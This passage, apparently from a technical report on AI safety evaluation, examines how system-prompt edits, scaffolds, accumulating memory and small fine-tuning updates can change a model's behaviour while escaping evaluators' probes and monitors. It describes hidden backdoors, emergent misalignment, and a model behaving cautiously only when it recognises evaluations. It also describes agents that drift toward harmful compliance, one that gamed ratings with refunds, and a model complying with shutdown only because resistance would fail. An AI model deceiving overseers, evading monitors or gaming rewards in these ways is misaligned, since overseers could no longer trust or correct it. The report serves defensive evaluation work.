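An evaluator who runs CKA on ordinary questions would get an alarm when an operator asks for bullet points, but might not get one when an operator deletes the safety instructions. Giving harmful requests to the configurations before and after the change and scoring the answers is a more direct test.

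### Two changes to Grok's instructions

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or television. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI gave this explanation nearly two days after the change and acknowledged that the change had bypassed its code review (Newsday, 2025). The company promised to publish its system prompts and, as CNBC reported, to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Almost any probe set would have caught this change, because the behaviour appeared on unrelated subjects.

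In July, Grok praised Hitler and repeated antisemitic tropes. Gold reports in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that xAI blamed a software update that had added old instructions to the prompt and was active for 16 hours. xAI said that the underlying language model was not the cause and that no other service using its models was affected.

To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes the three lines that xAI identified. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep it engaging. Only the first is obviously risky, and a reviewer could easily have approved the other two as matters of style. But in a thread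 of extremist posts, those two encouraged Grok to reply in kind. A probe set of isolated questions might have missed the problem, because the behaviour depended on the posts as well as the prompt.

xAI itself supplied the evidence that the prompt was responsible. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who found this explanation too easy to believe because a small prompt edit doesn't have this effect on other models. If the prompt was the cause, such behaviour was unusually easy to trigger in this model, and testing it under several prompts before release could have shown this.

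### Scaffolds and tools

A *scaffold* is the software that controls what text a model receives, how many times it is called, which tools it can use and what happens to its outputs. It can change what the whole system does even if the model's response to each call stays the same.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, used an automatic optimiser to improve a coding agent built on Qwen2.5-72B. The optimiser searched for a workflow that solved more programming problems and found one that writes three solutions and then selects from them. On a separate test of requests for harmful code, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The selection step favoured detailed solutions, and in one case chose a working malicious program over a harmless simulation.

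Selection alone could have this effect. If the model refused 36.3% of the time on each of three independent attempts, it would refuse all three in 0.363³, or 4.8%, of cases. A selection step that always preferred an answer to a refusal would therefore bring the refusal rate close to the measured 5.6%. Refusals of the same request are unlikely to be independent, so the close match may be partly luck. But in this example the KL divergence for each attempt would be zero, and only a test of the whole system would detect the change.

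*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared six leading models on four safety benchmarks, using 60,112 scored answers. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, appropriate refusal and *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Each model answered the same questions directly and through three scaffolds.

| Scaffold | How it works | Change in measured safety (points) |
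|---|---|---|
| ReAct | The model reasons and can use simple tools, for up to five rounds | −0.8 |
| Critic | A second copy reviews the answer, and the first may revise it | −0.8 |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the task, works on each part separately and combines the results | −7.3 |

Gringras decided in advance to treat changes within 2 points as equivalent to no change, and ReAct and the critic both met that standard. But the averages hide large differences between models. On sycophancy, map-reduce lowered the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8, for an average gain of 1 point. Gringras concludes that safety testing has to cover each specific configuration.

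Some of the map-reduce effect may come from the test rather than the models. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and splitting a question into parts usually removed the answer options, so the model worked on an open-ended question until the last step. In a separate experiment, removing the options changed safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, although the two formats also used different scoring methods. Identifying refusals by keywords instead of with an AI judge would also have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. Evaluators who compare two scaffolds should therefore check that the model still receives the whole question, and score both sets of answers the same way.

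Tools create a further difficulty because the harm may come from what a tool does rather than from what the model writes. In 25 tests, Shao and colleagues first gave agents a harmless task for which they might build a tool, such as unpacking an archive. They then gave them a similar task in which using the tool carelessly could be dangerous, such as unpacking an archive that contains a file path designed to overwrite system files. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. A judge that reads only the final answer could miss these unsafe actions, so evaluators need to run the tools in an isolated environment and inspect the effects.

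The system prompt can also change how safely an agent uses its tools. When Shao and colleagues offered agents 371 code projects with hidden malicious code, the most cautious model, a version of Qwen3-235B, refused to turn them into tools only 7.3% of the time. Adding an instruction to check each project's safety beforehand raised that rate to 69.0%. Testing the prompt and the tools separately would not reveal this interaction.

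### Memory that accumulates in use

An agent with a memory saves notes from past tasks. When a new task arrives, the software retrieves the notes that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt. The model's input therefore depends on what the agent has done since testers verified it, even if nobody has edited anything.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether harmless experience can make agents less safe. They let agents build up a memory from ordinary web and household tasks, then measured how often the agents carried out harmful tasks. In one set of experiments, where the memory was fixed before testing, this rate rose for all seven models on all three tests. Some of the increases were small, but all 21 comparisons are unlikely to have moved in the same direction by chance.

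A longer prompt can by itself change a model's behaviour. To control for this, Zhao and colleagues removed the retrieved notes and lengthened the system instructions by the same amount. The table gives the percentage of harmful browser tasks carried out in a second set of experiments, in which the memory grew during use.

| Model | Without memory | With memory | Longer instructions, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|
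| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the notes therefore caused most of the increase. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which an agent had switched from safe to unsafe behaviour. Most involved notes on how to complete a task, which seem to have made the agent more inclined to act than to refuse. In the household test, however, 18% to 39% of the switches occurred because the notes helped the agent produce correctly formatted commands. Those agents may have been just as willing to do harm without the notes, but less able to. Comparing completed harmful tasks can't separate the two explanations, so evaluators should also record what the agent attempted.

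Retrieving more notes made agents less safe, even though each note was harmless. Adding notes about refusing harmful tasks reduced this effect, but it also made agents refuse harmless tasks.

Shao and colleagues found a larger effect in a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B. After three rounds of summarising strategies from ordinary programming tasks, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent neither refused nor succeeded. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised refusals to just 66.9%.

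Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 50 and had collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings. This was a single run with ten test questions, but it shows why the amount of text added to a memory is a poor measure of drift.

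Output and activation measures can detect these effects only if the probes go through the live memory system. Retrieval also depends on the question, so a probe that doesn't resemble any past task may not retrieve the relevant notes. And if the agent saves notes during the test, the test changes the memory. Evaluators should therefore run probes on a copy of the memory and compare the results with those from the verified version's memory.

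Comparing each state only with the one before it would miss gradual decline. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent keeps modifying itself and its safe behaviour falls by 1% every generation. No single step would look alarming, but after 50 generations only about 60% of the original safe behaviour would remain (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.6).

### Learning during deployment

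Under continual learning, the weights also update during use, so weight distance would no longer be zero, but the verdict would lose its validity in a similar way. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a coding assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. Some users object to its refusals, many for legitimate reasons, and the assistant learns that giving in satisfies users. Over thousands of conversations, it refuses less and less, even though no one has attacked it. It might also learn to recognise evaluations by their style and behave more cautiously during them.

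Testing continuously would not fully solve the problem, because the model could learn from the tests. There would also be no natural points at which to declare a new version. The initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its evaluated state, logging what it learns, and separating the parts that learn from the parts responsible for safe behaviour. It acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed and that the leading models do not yet learn continually at scale.

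Experiments on memory suggest that part of the problem already exists. In those by Zhao and colleagues, no single note was harmful, so there was no obvious one to delete. Operators can still restore the whole memory to its verified state, which undoes the change exactly but loses everything useful the agent has learned since then.

### What should count as the verified object

If a verdict applies to the weights alone, one round of testing covers every product built on the model, which helps a developer who can't test the system prompts of thousands of customers. It also emphasizes whether the model behaves well under pressure, the concern behind Bicking's criticism of Grok. But such a verdict is a claim about every possible prompt, scaffold and memory, which no finite set of tests can support. Gringras's results show that it is hard to predict even the direction in which a model will change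 under a new scaffold.

Defining the object as the *weights plus a fixed configuration* matches what testers observed. xAI said that it tested Grok with its system prompt and tools before release, so the July update altered a configuration it had already tested. Under this definition, the update would have immediately invalidated the old verdict. However, trivial changes, such as correcting a spelling mistake or an agent saving its first note, would also require a new verification, and operators would probably start to ignore the rule.

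A third option is to verify the *weights plus a permitted range of configurations*. The developer might allow operators to change the persona and choose from four approved tools, but not to remove the safety instructions or keep more than 50 notes in memory. Evaluators then test configurations across that range, including those they expect to be most dangerous. The verdict still applies after changes within the range, but any change outside it requires new tests.

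This option is the most practical for products that change often, but it takes many tests. Ten personas, four sets of tools, three memory states and two reasoning settings make 240 combinations. Running 300 probes on each would take 72,000 trials, and passing all 300 would still only show that a combination's failure rate was probably below about 1%. Testing a random sample of combinations takes fewer trials but may miss a rare bad combination, which a malicious operator could look for. Memory is especially hard to limit this way because a cap on the number of notes doesn't restrict what they contain.

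A test therefore shows only how the model behaves in the configuration that evaluators tested, meaning its weights together with a particular system prompt, set of tools and memory. Evaluators can reasonably extend the verdict to a permitted range of configurations if they have tested combinations across that range. A verdict on the weights alone needs evidence that the model behaves acceptably even under prompts chosen to make it fail.

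### Version pinning and configuration hashing

All three definitions require operators to know when something has changed. *Version pinning* means requesting a specific, dated version of a model or tool instead of a name such as "latest", which the provider can redirect to a newer version. Pinning works only if the provider supplies the requested version and someone checks that it did. Gringras had to discard 2,000 answers attributed to Gemini 3 Pro because Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them.

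*Configuration hashing* checks for changes in everything the operator can see. The operator puts the model version, system prompt, tool definitions, settings and memory into one file in a fixed order, then applies a cryptographic hash function. The common function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit string that is practically certain to change if even one character of the file changes. If the operator stores this string with the verdict, later checks take almost no computation.

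The hash can't show how large a change is, because hash functions are designed to scramble their input. Adding a space to the system prompt and deleting its safety instructions would each flip about half of the 256 bits. Hashing each component separately shows which one changed, but operators still have to compare the system's behaviour before and after to find out whether the change matters. A memory that grows daily would change the overall hash every day, so it needs its own hash and a schedule of behavioural tests.

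A matching hash shows only that the hashed text is unchanged. Willison searched the history of xAI's published Grok prompts and did not find the line about not being afraid to offend people, so anyone hashing the published prompt would have missed the July change. He also reports signs that OpenAI adds a hidden system prompt to GPT-5 when customers use it through the API. If so, a customer's hash of their own instructions could still match after OpenAI had changed the hidden prompt.

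## Why a small measured change can hide a large change in values

An evaluator can measure little or no change after an update even though the model's values have changed a lot. This can happen because different values can produce the same answers, a small update can have broad effects, the verified model may already have been fragile, or a change may show only on rare inputs. It has happened in practice with Kaplan's reasoning model, whose default configuration hid a 30-point drift.

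### The same answers from different values

Suppose a model accepts being shut down because it supports human oversight, but after an update it accepts only because it expects resistance to fail. If resistance would fail in every probe, both versions could give the same answers with the same probabilities, and the total variation and KL divergence on the probe set would be zero. The versions would behave differently only where resistance could succeed, and testers have good reasons not to create that situation. Santos-Grueiro's result implies that more probes of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

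Experiments can't show this gap directly, but they can show how much a single behavioural score leaves out. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets chosen to cause broad misbehaviour, such as insecure code and incorrect financial advice. They scored the 104 resulting models on the eight open-ended questions that most research in this area uses, such as how to make a quick buck, and on 3,202 items covering eight specific behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy.

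Of the 1,317 pairs of models with the same score on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. (On this scale, 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the behaviour has become as common as it could be.) A model could score zero on the questions and still have changed. On average across the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions but raised discrimination by 0.18. Training on misaligned mathematics answers also resulted in a score of zero but raised deception by 0.31.

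The deception score of 0.31 represents a rise of only about 9 to 17 percentage points, because it measures the share of the remaining gap that closed, and the original models already gave deceptive answers 46–70% of the time. The eight questions also tracked the average shift across all behaviours well, with a correlation of 0.84. A short probe set can therefore show roughly how much a model has changed while missing the behaviour that changed most.

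### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on one narrow task can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered the best-known example, *emergent misalignment*, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code that didn't acknowledge its flaws. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned responses as roughly 20% for GPT-4o, about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for an open Qwen coding model.

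Betley and colleagues also trained control models, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Models trained on secure answers to the same requests stayed aligned. Models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class, apparently did too. Betley and colleagues suggested that hidden flaws in code imply a malicious author, while flaws the user asked for do not.

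A tiny update can cause a large change in values. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Turner and colleagues that produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 LoRA adapter. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, such an adapter holds 8,192 numbers, about 0.05% as many as the matrix. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code at several ranks and found that the smallest update did the most damage outside coding.

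| Training method | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | about 0.3% |

Their explanation is that a rank-1 update has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training strengthens an existing tendency to misbehave that helps with the task. This pattern doesn't always hold. Versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters were misaligned in at most about 2% of responses at every rank, and full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made the 32-billion-parameter model misaligned in about 22%. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the rank alone whether a narrow update is safe.

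Turner and colleagues also reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour during training. If such transitions were common, two checkpoints only a few steps apart might need different alignment verdicts. Rao and colleagues looked for a transition while training Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. They reproduced the misalignment but found no internal transition that reliably occurred with it. The adapter's weights changed direction sharply at around step 200 of the first phase, without a matching change in behaviour, and oscillated in later phases whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

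Forty examples of safe advice seemed to cure the model of misalignment and even protect it against another round of risky advice. This was largely an artefact of the safe answers being much longer than the risky ones. Once the lengths matched, the model could become misaligned again.

Emergent misalignment can be partly predicted from the original model's activations. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used those activations to measure how far each of 822 prompts was from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, the model gave worse answers to the closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure uses the best layer and averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate. Changing only the format of the training data, for example by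 rewriting medical advice as code, cut the misalignment by about half. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the original model's activations on test prompts could help predict its alignment scores after fine-tuning.

An evaluator who has the training data can use this relation to choose probes close to that data. Probes from the original verdict may be too far from the new data to detect the effect. But reading the data is not always enough to judge the risk. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any that contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still cause misalignment.

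Some recent models seem to resist emergent misalignment. Across the 13 datasets that Domingues and colleagues used, fine-tuning raised the misalignment rate of Qwen3.8-27B only from 13.5% to 13.7%. They suggest that the model's unusual architecture may have limited what LoRA could change, since the adapters reached the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. The small change may therefore reflect the training method more than the model's robustness.

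### Harmless training that weakens refusals

The training data doesn't need to contain anything harmful. For *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues used an AI model to write 1,000 harmless questions and answers, checked them by hand and translated them into eight other languages. They fine-tuned six small models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) on each language separately, then measured how often the models complied with 440 harmful requests.

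Gemma 3 1B originally complied with 30.2% of the requests in English. It complied with 65.5% after training on the English data and 76.8% after training on the Hindi data. These runs used strong training settings, but gentler ones still raised compliance to 37–45%. General ability, as measured by a short knowledge test, did not consistently rise or fall with compliance.

The test language could reverse the conclusion. Gemma 3 4B generally refused more harmful requests in English after training in another language. But after training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before, which an English-only probe set would have missed.

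Hawkins and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning had shifted the direction in each model's activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts. The smallest shifts went with the largest increases in compliance in both Llama models, but with more refusals in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B. A small shift could therefore accompany opposite changes in behaviour. The measurement was coarse, since it used 88 prompts and reduced each shift to two dimensions, but the results don't support treating a small shift as safe.

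### Verified models that one training step can break

In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Bakman and colleagues distinguish alignment before and after an update. Let O be a set of forbidden pairs, each consisting of an input x and an unacceptable output y, such as a request for bomb-making instructions and a useful answer. A model f has *static alignment* if f(x) ≠ y for every pair in O. It has *post-update alignment* for a dataset V if this remains true after one training step on V, whatever the size of the step:

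θ₊ = θ − α∇L(θ; V), for every α ≥ 0,

where θ is the model's weights, L is the training error and α is the step size. Setting α to zero leaves the model unchanged, so a model with post-update alignment must also have static alignment.

The theorem holds for any non-empty O and V, under mild technical conditions. Static alignment does not imply post-update alignment, and no black-box test can certify post-update alignment, even with unlimited questions. Testing every possible input would reveal exactly what function the model computes, but two sets of weights can compute the same function and respond differently to the same training step.

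The weight rescaling discussed earlier is a simple example. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b. In one version a and b are both 1, and in another a is 10 and b is 0.1. Both versions return every input unchanged. One training step towards an output of 2 for an input of 1, using half the squared error and a step size of 0.01, raises the first version's output to 1.02 and the second's to 2.00.

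In a larger network, the same freedom to change weights without changing outputs can link unrelated inputs. If the network has two layers of weights, a training step on one input that changes the second layer shifts the output for another input in proportion to the dot product of the two inputs' hidden activations. If those activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the dot product is 0 and the other output doesn't change. Multiplying the first layer by an invertible matrix A and the second by its inverse preserves every output, but it can turn the activations into (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose dot product is 1. Training on a harmless question would then also change the answer to the other question, and the proof uses an A that makes the new answer a forbidden one.

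A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden answers a model can hide in this way has no upper limit and can grow in proportion to the number of hidden parameters. In an experiment, Llama 3.2 3B could conceal random sequences until a training step revealed them, and the number it could conceal grew roughly in line with the rank of its LoRA adapter.

Bakman and colleagues built fragile versions of two language models and tested them before and after a single training step on harmless data. The data came from Alpaca and Dolly, which are collections of general instructions with answers, and GSM8K, which contains mathematics problems. The researchers had not used these Alpaca examples to build the models.

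| Fragile model and test | Before | After Alpaca | After Dolly | After GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: safe answers on AdvBench | 95.4% | 9.4% | 22.3% | 92.3% |
| Mistral: safe answers on AdvBench | 94.8% | 23.2% | 8.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama: correct answers on TriviaQA | 54.9% | 8.1% | 52.6% | 54.9% |
| Mistral: correct answers on TriviaQA | 61.4% | 14.1% | 18.5% | 52.8% |
| Llama: private information recovered | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
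| Mistral: private information recovered | 0% | 100% | 17.5% | 0% |

The trivia questions test honesty, because the fragile models started giving deliberately false answers. The privacy test uses facts the model was supposed to have forgotten about fictitious authors.

The researchers deliberately made these models fragile, and their controls suggest that such fragility isn't typical, since the same steps changed the ordinary versions' scores by less than 7 percentage points. They also could not produce the effect with a step ten times smaller. Even so, a good verdict does not guarantee that a model will still behave well after a tiny, harmless update. Testing after the update would have exposed most of these failures immediately, although the retested model could still be fragile to the next update.

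The theorem does not apply to a tester with white-box access, who can copy the model's weights, apply a training step and test the result. But this only covers the updates the tester tries. A tester who trained the fragile Llama only on mathematics problems would have found it almost as safe as before, so the trial should use the data that the developer plans to train on.

### Changes that appear only on rare inputs

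If an update changes a model's behaviour on only one request in a million, the average total variation over all requests is at most 0.000001. A sample of 3,000 random requests would have about a 0.3% chance of including an affected one.

Training data that mixes harmful and harmless examples can unintentionally produce a version of this problem. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard eight questions were misaligned. But the rate was 25.0% when a system prompt told the model to format its answers as Python strings, as in the code examples. With that prompt, the rate was 22.3% even when only a fifth of the training examples were insecure code.

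The same method overturned one of the original control results. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code written for educational purposes still looked aligned on the standard questions. When Dubiński and colleagues presented the questions as material for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned.

Further training on harmless conversations helped much more than mixing did. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o's rate with the Python prompt was only 0.41%, still above the original model's rate of zero.

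Dubiński and colleagues also tested training a model under a system prompt that tells it that it is malicious, a technique meant to stop misbehaviour from spreading. GPT-4.1 trained this way on insecure code gave misaligned answers under some harmless prompts, including one that asked for honesty. It did so especially often under a prompt closely resembling the instructions xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour in July 2025. The original GPT-4.1 stayed aligned under the same prompt. A prompt edit can therefore expose a problem left by earlier training, although there is no evidence that this happened with Grok.

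Someone who wants to hide a change can make it much harder to find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering the application slightly. They prove that such a backdoor can be added to any classifier so that, without the key, no feasible amount of computation will find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. The proof assumes that digital signatures, which also protect software updates and online payments, are secure.

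"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that, for some simple types of network, even someone with the weights and the training data cannot feasibly tell a model with a backdoor from an honestly trained one. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. This method inserts the backdoor through the random numbers used in the original training, so the verified version could already contain it, and comparing that version with its successor would not reveal it.

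These are existence proofs about classifiers, and they do not show that anyone has hidden such a backdoor in a deployed language model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a more common attack can't achieve the same secrecy. If the attacker's rule enters the model only through the labels on training examples, the training process must be able to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can learn it too. In experiments on four language models, attackers installed a learnable rule and defenders reconstructed it with similar accuracy, between 85% and 94%. When the rule was too hard to learn, both did no better than chance.

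This result concerns working out a backdoor's rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. The defender also needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which an evaluator lacks when the trigger is rare and unknown.

### How far internal traces help

Narrow harmful training has usually left traces in a model's activations that evaluators can detect even on unrelated text. Drake and Eberstadt found such a trace in their insecure-code experiments. They identified a direction in the activations associated with misaligned answers. The cosine between this direction and the change caused by training was 0.17 for the rank-1 update and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. The weight changes from rank-32 training on insecure code were 3.7 times as concentrated on this direction as expected by chance, compared with 1.7 times for secure code. An evaluator who measured this direction could have distinguished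 the harmful low-rank update from its harmless control.

However, the evaluator needs examples of misaligned behaviour to find the direction, and a direction found from one kind of training may not detect misalignment from another. Li and colleagues found that, in an Olmo model, the misalignment directions for bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. A monitor built on bad medical advice could easily miss misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

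Mixing harmless text into the training data weakens such traces. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, it also kept the standard questions from revealing the misalignment, so both kinds of check could miss the same change.

### Large changes that do little harm

A large measured change can also overstate the change in values. In five of the six models that Hawkins and colleagues tested, training on English data shifted the activations most, yet the English-trained versions often stayed closest to the original model's rate of harmful compliance.

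Drake and Eberstadt found the same mismatch in Qwen2.5-32B. Full fine-tuning on insecure code moved the model's activations about 1.75 times as far as the rank-1 update did, yet almost none of its answers outside coding were misaligned. A rule requiring new tests above a fixed distance could have flagged the fully fine-tuned model and passed the rank-1 version, even though the rank-1 version gave misaligned answers about 30 times as often.

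## How confidence in a verdict should fall as measured change grows

A measured change can put an upper bound on how much worse a model has become, although no single distance separates safe updates from dangerous ones. The usefulness of that bound depends on the measure and on how rare the failure is.

### What a small divergence guarantees

Suppose the verdict is that a bad event, such as useful help with building a weapon, happens in at most 1 in 10,000 conversations. After an update, evaluators measure a KL divergence of 0.02 nats per conversation between the new version and the verified one, on the same mix of requests.

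For a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to √(0.02/2), or 0.10. No event's probability can have risen by more than 10 percentage points, so the new rate is at most about 10%, a thousand times the old limit of 0.01%.

A sharper limit comes from sorting all conversations into two groups, those with the bad event and those without. Merging outcomes can't increase KL divergence, so if p is the old rate and q the new one,

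q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ 0.02.

With p at 0.0001, the largest possible q is about 0.0063, which makes the first term 0.026 and the second −0.006. The bad event could therefore occur in 0.63% of conversations, 63 times the original rate. KL alone can't give a tighter upper limit, because a version that made every bad conversation 63 times as likely, and all others slightly less likely, would have exactly this divergence.

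A limit on the worst-case ratio is much stronger. If no conversation has become more than 1.65 times as likely, the bad conversations together are also at most 1.65 times as likely, so a rate of 1 in 10,000 can rise to at most 1.65 in 10,000. The table shows the highest new rate possible under each limit.

| Verified rate | Pinsker, 0.02 nats | Binary KL, 0.02 nats | No ratio above 1.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
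| 10% | 20% | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| 1% | 11% | 3.6% | 1.65% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 0.63% | 0.0165% |
| 0.0001% | 10% | 0.29% | 0.000165% |

A bound on KL limits changes in common events reasonably well and changes in rare ones badly, because KL is an average. Even a 63-fold rise in a rare event adds little to the total because it affects so few conversations. To guarantee that a rate of 1 in 10,000 had at most doubled, the divergence would have to be below 0.00004 nats. The guarantee also depends on the direction of the divergence. Anchoring limits forward KL, which averages over the verified version's conversations. At 0.02 nats of forward KL, an event could occur at a rate of about 2% even if it never happened before.

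Even an exact reading of 0.02 nats is therefore of little use for this verdict. About 475 clean trials of the new version would also rule out a rate above 0.63% at 95% confidence, whereas establishing the original limit takes about 30,000 trials.

Checking the divergence on each input separately gives more information than averaging it. Usama and Qadir prove that a model's preferred answer to a question can change only if the forward KL on that question is at least g²/2, where g is the gap between the old version's two highest answer probabilities. If the gap is 0.4, for example, the preferred answer can change only if the KL is at least 0.08 nats. Across their 256 trained variants, the limit on leakage calculated this way was typically about twice the true figure. But the proof covers only the preferred answer, and a model can keep the same preference while giving a harmful answer once in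 a hundred conversations.

### Why sampling can't establish a worst-case ratio

The ratio limit has a precedent in copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a model with a "safe" one that never saw a particular work. If the model is at most k times as likely as the safe model to produce any given output, it is also at most k times as likely to copy the work. They prove a similar result for KL, but only if the log of the ratio is close to its average for nearly all outputs, and they have to add the probability of the exceptions to the limit. In the weapons example, the exceptions are the bad conversations, so the KL result gives no protection.

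Nobody can measure the worst-case ratio by sampling answers, because the output with the largest ratio may be so rare that it never appears in the sample. The proof comes from research on *differential privacy*, which protects individuals by requiring that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any output by at most a fixed factor. Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy*, prove that no black-box method can estimate this factor without further assumptions, however low the precision and confidence required.

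Gilbert and McMillan (2018) point out in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy* that a small total variation doesn't limit the ratio between the two versions' probabilities of an output. If the new version differs only in saying something once in a billion conversations that the old version never could, the total variation is one in a billion but the ratio is infinite. Gorla and colleagues can estimate the ratio if the probabilities vary smoothly from one output to the next, but that is a poor assumption for text, where one word can turn a refusal into compliance.

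Evaluators who can read both versions' token probabilities can do better by sampling conversations from the new version and calculating the ratio for each one. If none of 30,000 exceeds 1.65, then at 95% confidence at most 1 in 10,000 conversations does, and the bad event's rate is at most 1.65 + 1 = 2.65 in 10,000. Testing the same 30,000 conversations directly and finding no bad event would give a tighter limit of 1 in 10,000, but the ratio check needs no judge and covers every kind of bad event that the old verdict limited.

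Few real updates would pass, because the ratios of successive tokens multiply. In a 500-token answer, a total ratio of 1.65 allows each token's probability to rise by an average of only 0.1%. A developer could instead enforce the limit by running both versions, discarding any answer whose ratio is above 1.65 and sampling another. If this discarded 1% of answers, the remaining ones would have a ratio of at most 1.65/0.99, or 1.67. However, the developer would have to keep the old model running, and the filter would also discard many of the answers that the update was meant to introduce.

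### When a few outcomes do most of the harm

So far the bad event has been something that either happens or doesn't. If harms vary greatly in size, even a tiny KL divergence may put no limit on the average harm.

The result comes from work on training with human feedback, in which developers reward a model for high scores and penalise KL divergence from the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as true usefulness plus an error. If the scores have a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare, a model can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. When the heavy tail comes from the errors, such a model might be no more useful than the original.

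By the same mathematics, the more extreme a harm is, the less divergence it takes to add a given amount to the average harm. Suppose the verified version has a 1/t² chance of causing a harm of at least t units. Raising the chance of a harm of at least 10,000 units from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1,000 adds at least 10 units to the average, with a divergence of 0.0105 nats. Raising the chance of a harm of at least a million units from 1 in a trillion to 1 in 100,000 also adds at least 10 units, but with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats.

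Kwa and colleagues show that such models exist, but not that training will find them. If the tail is light, a small divergence does limit the average. Scores from the two open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed. If 1% of a model's answers had used the highest-scoring text their search could find, the divergence would have been about 13 nats and the average score would have risen by less than 0.03. These findings concern reward scores, so they are little evidence about the harm an AI agent could do with access to a bank account or a power grid. A worst-case ratio of 1.65 would limit the average harm to 1.65 times its old level, whatever the shape of the tail.

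### How small changes add up

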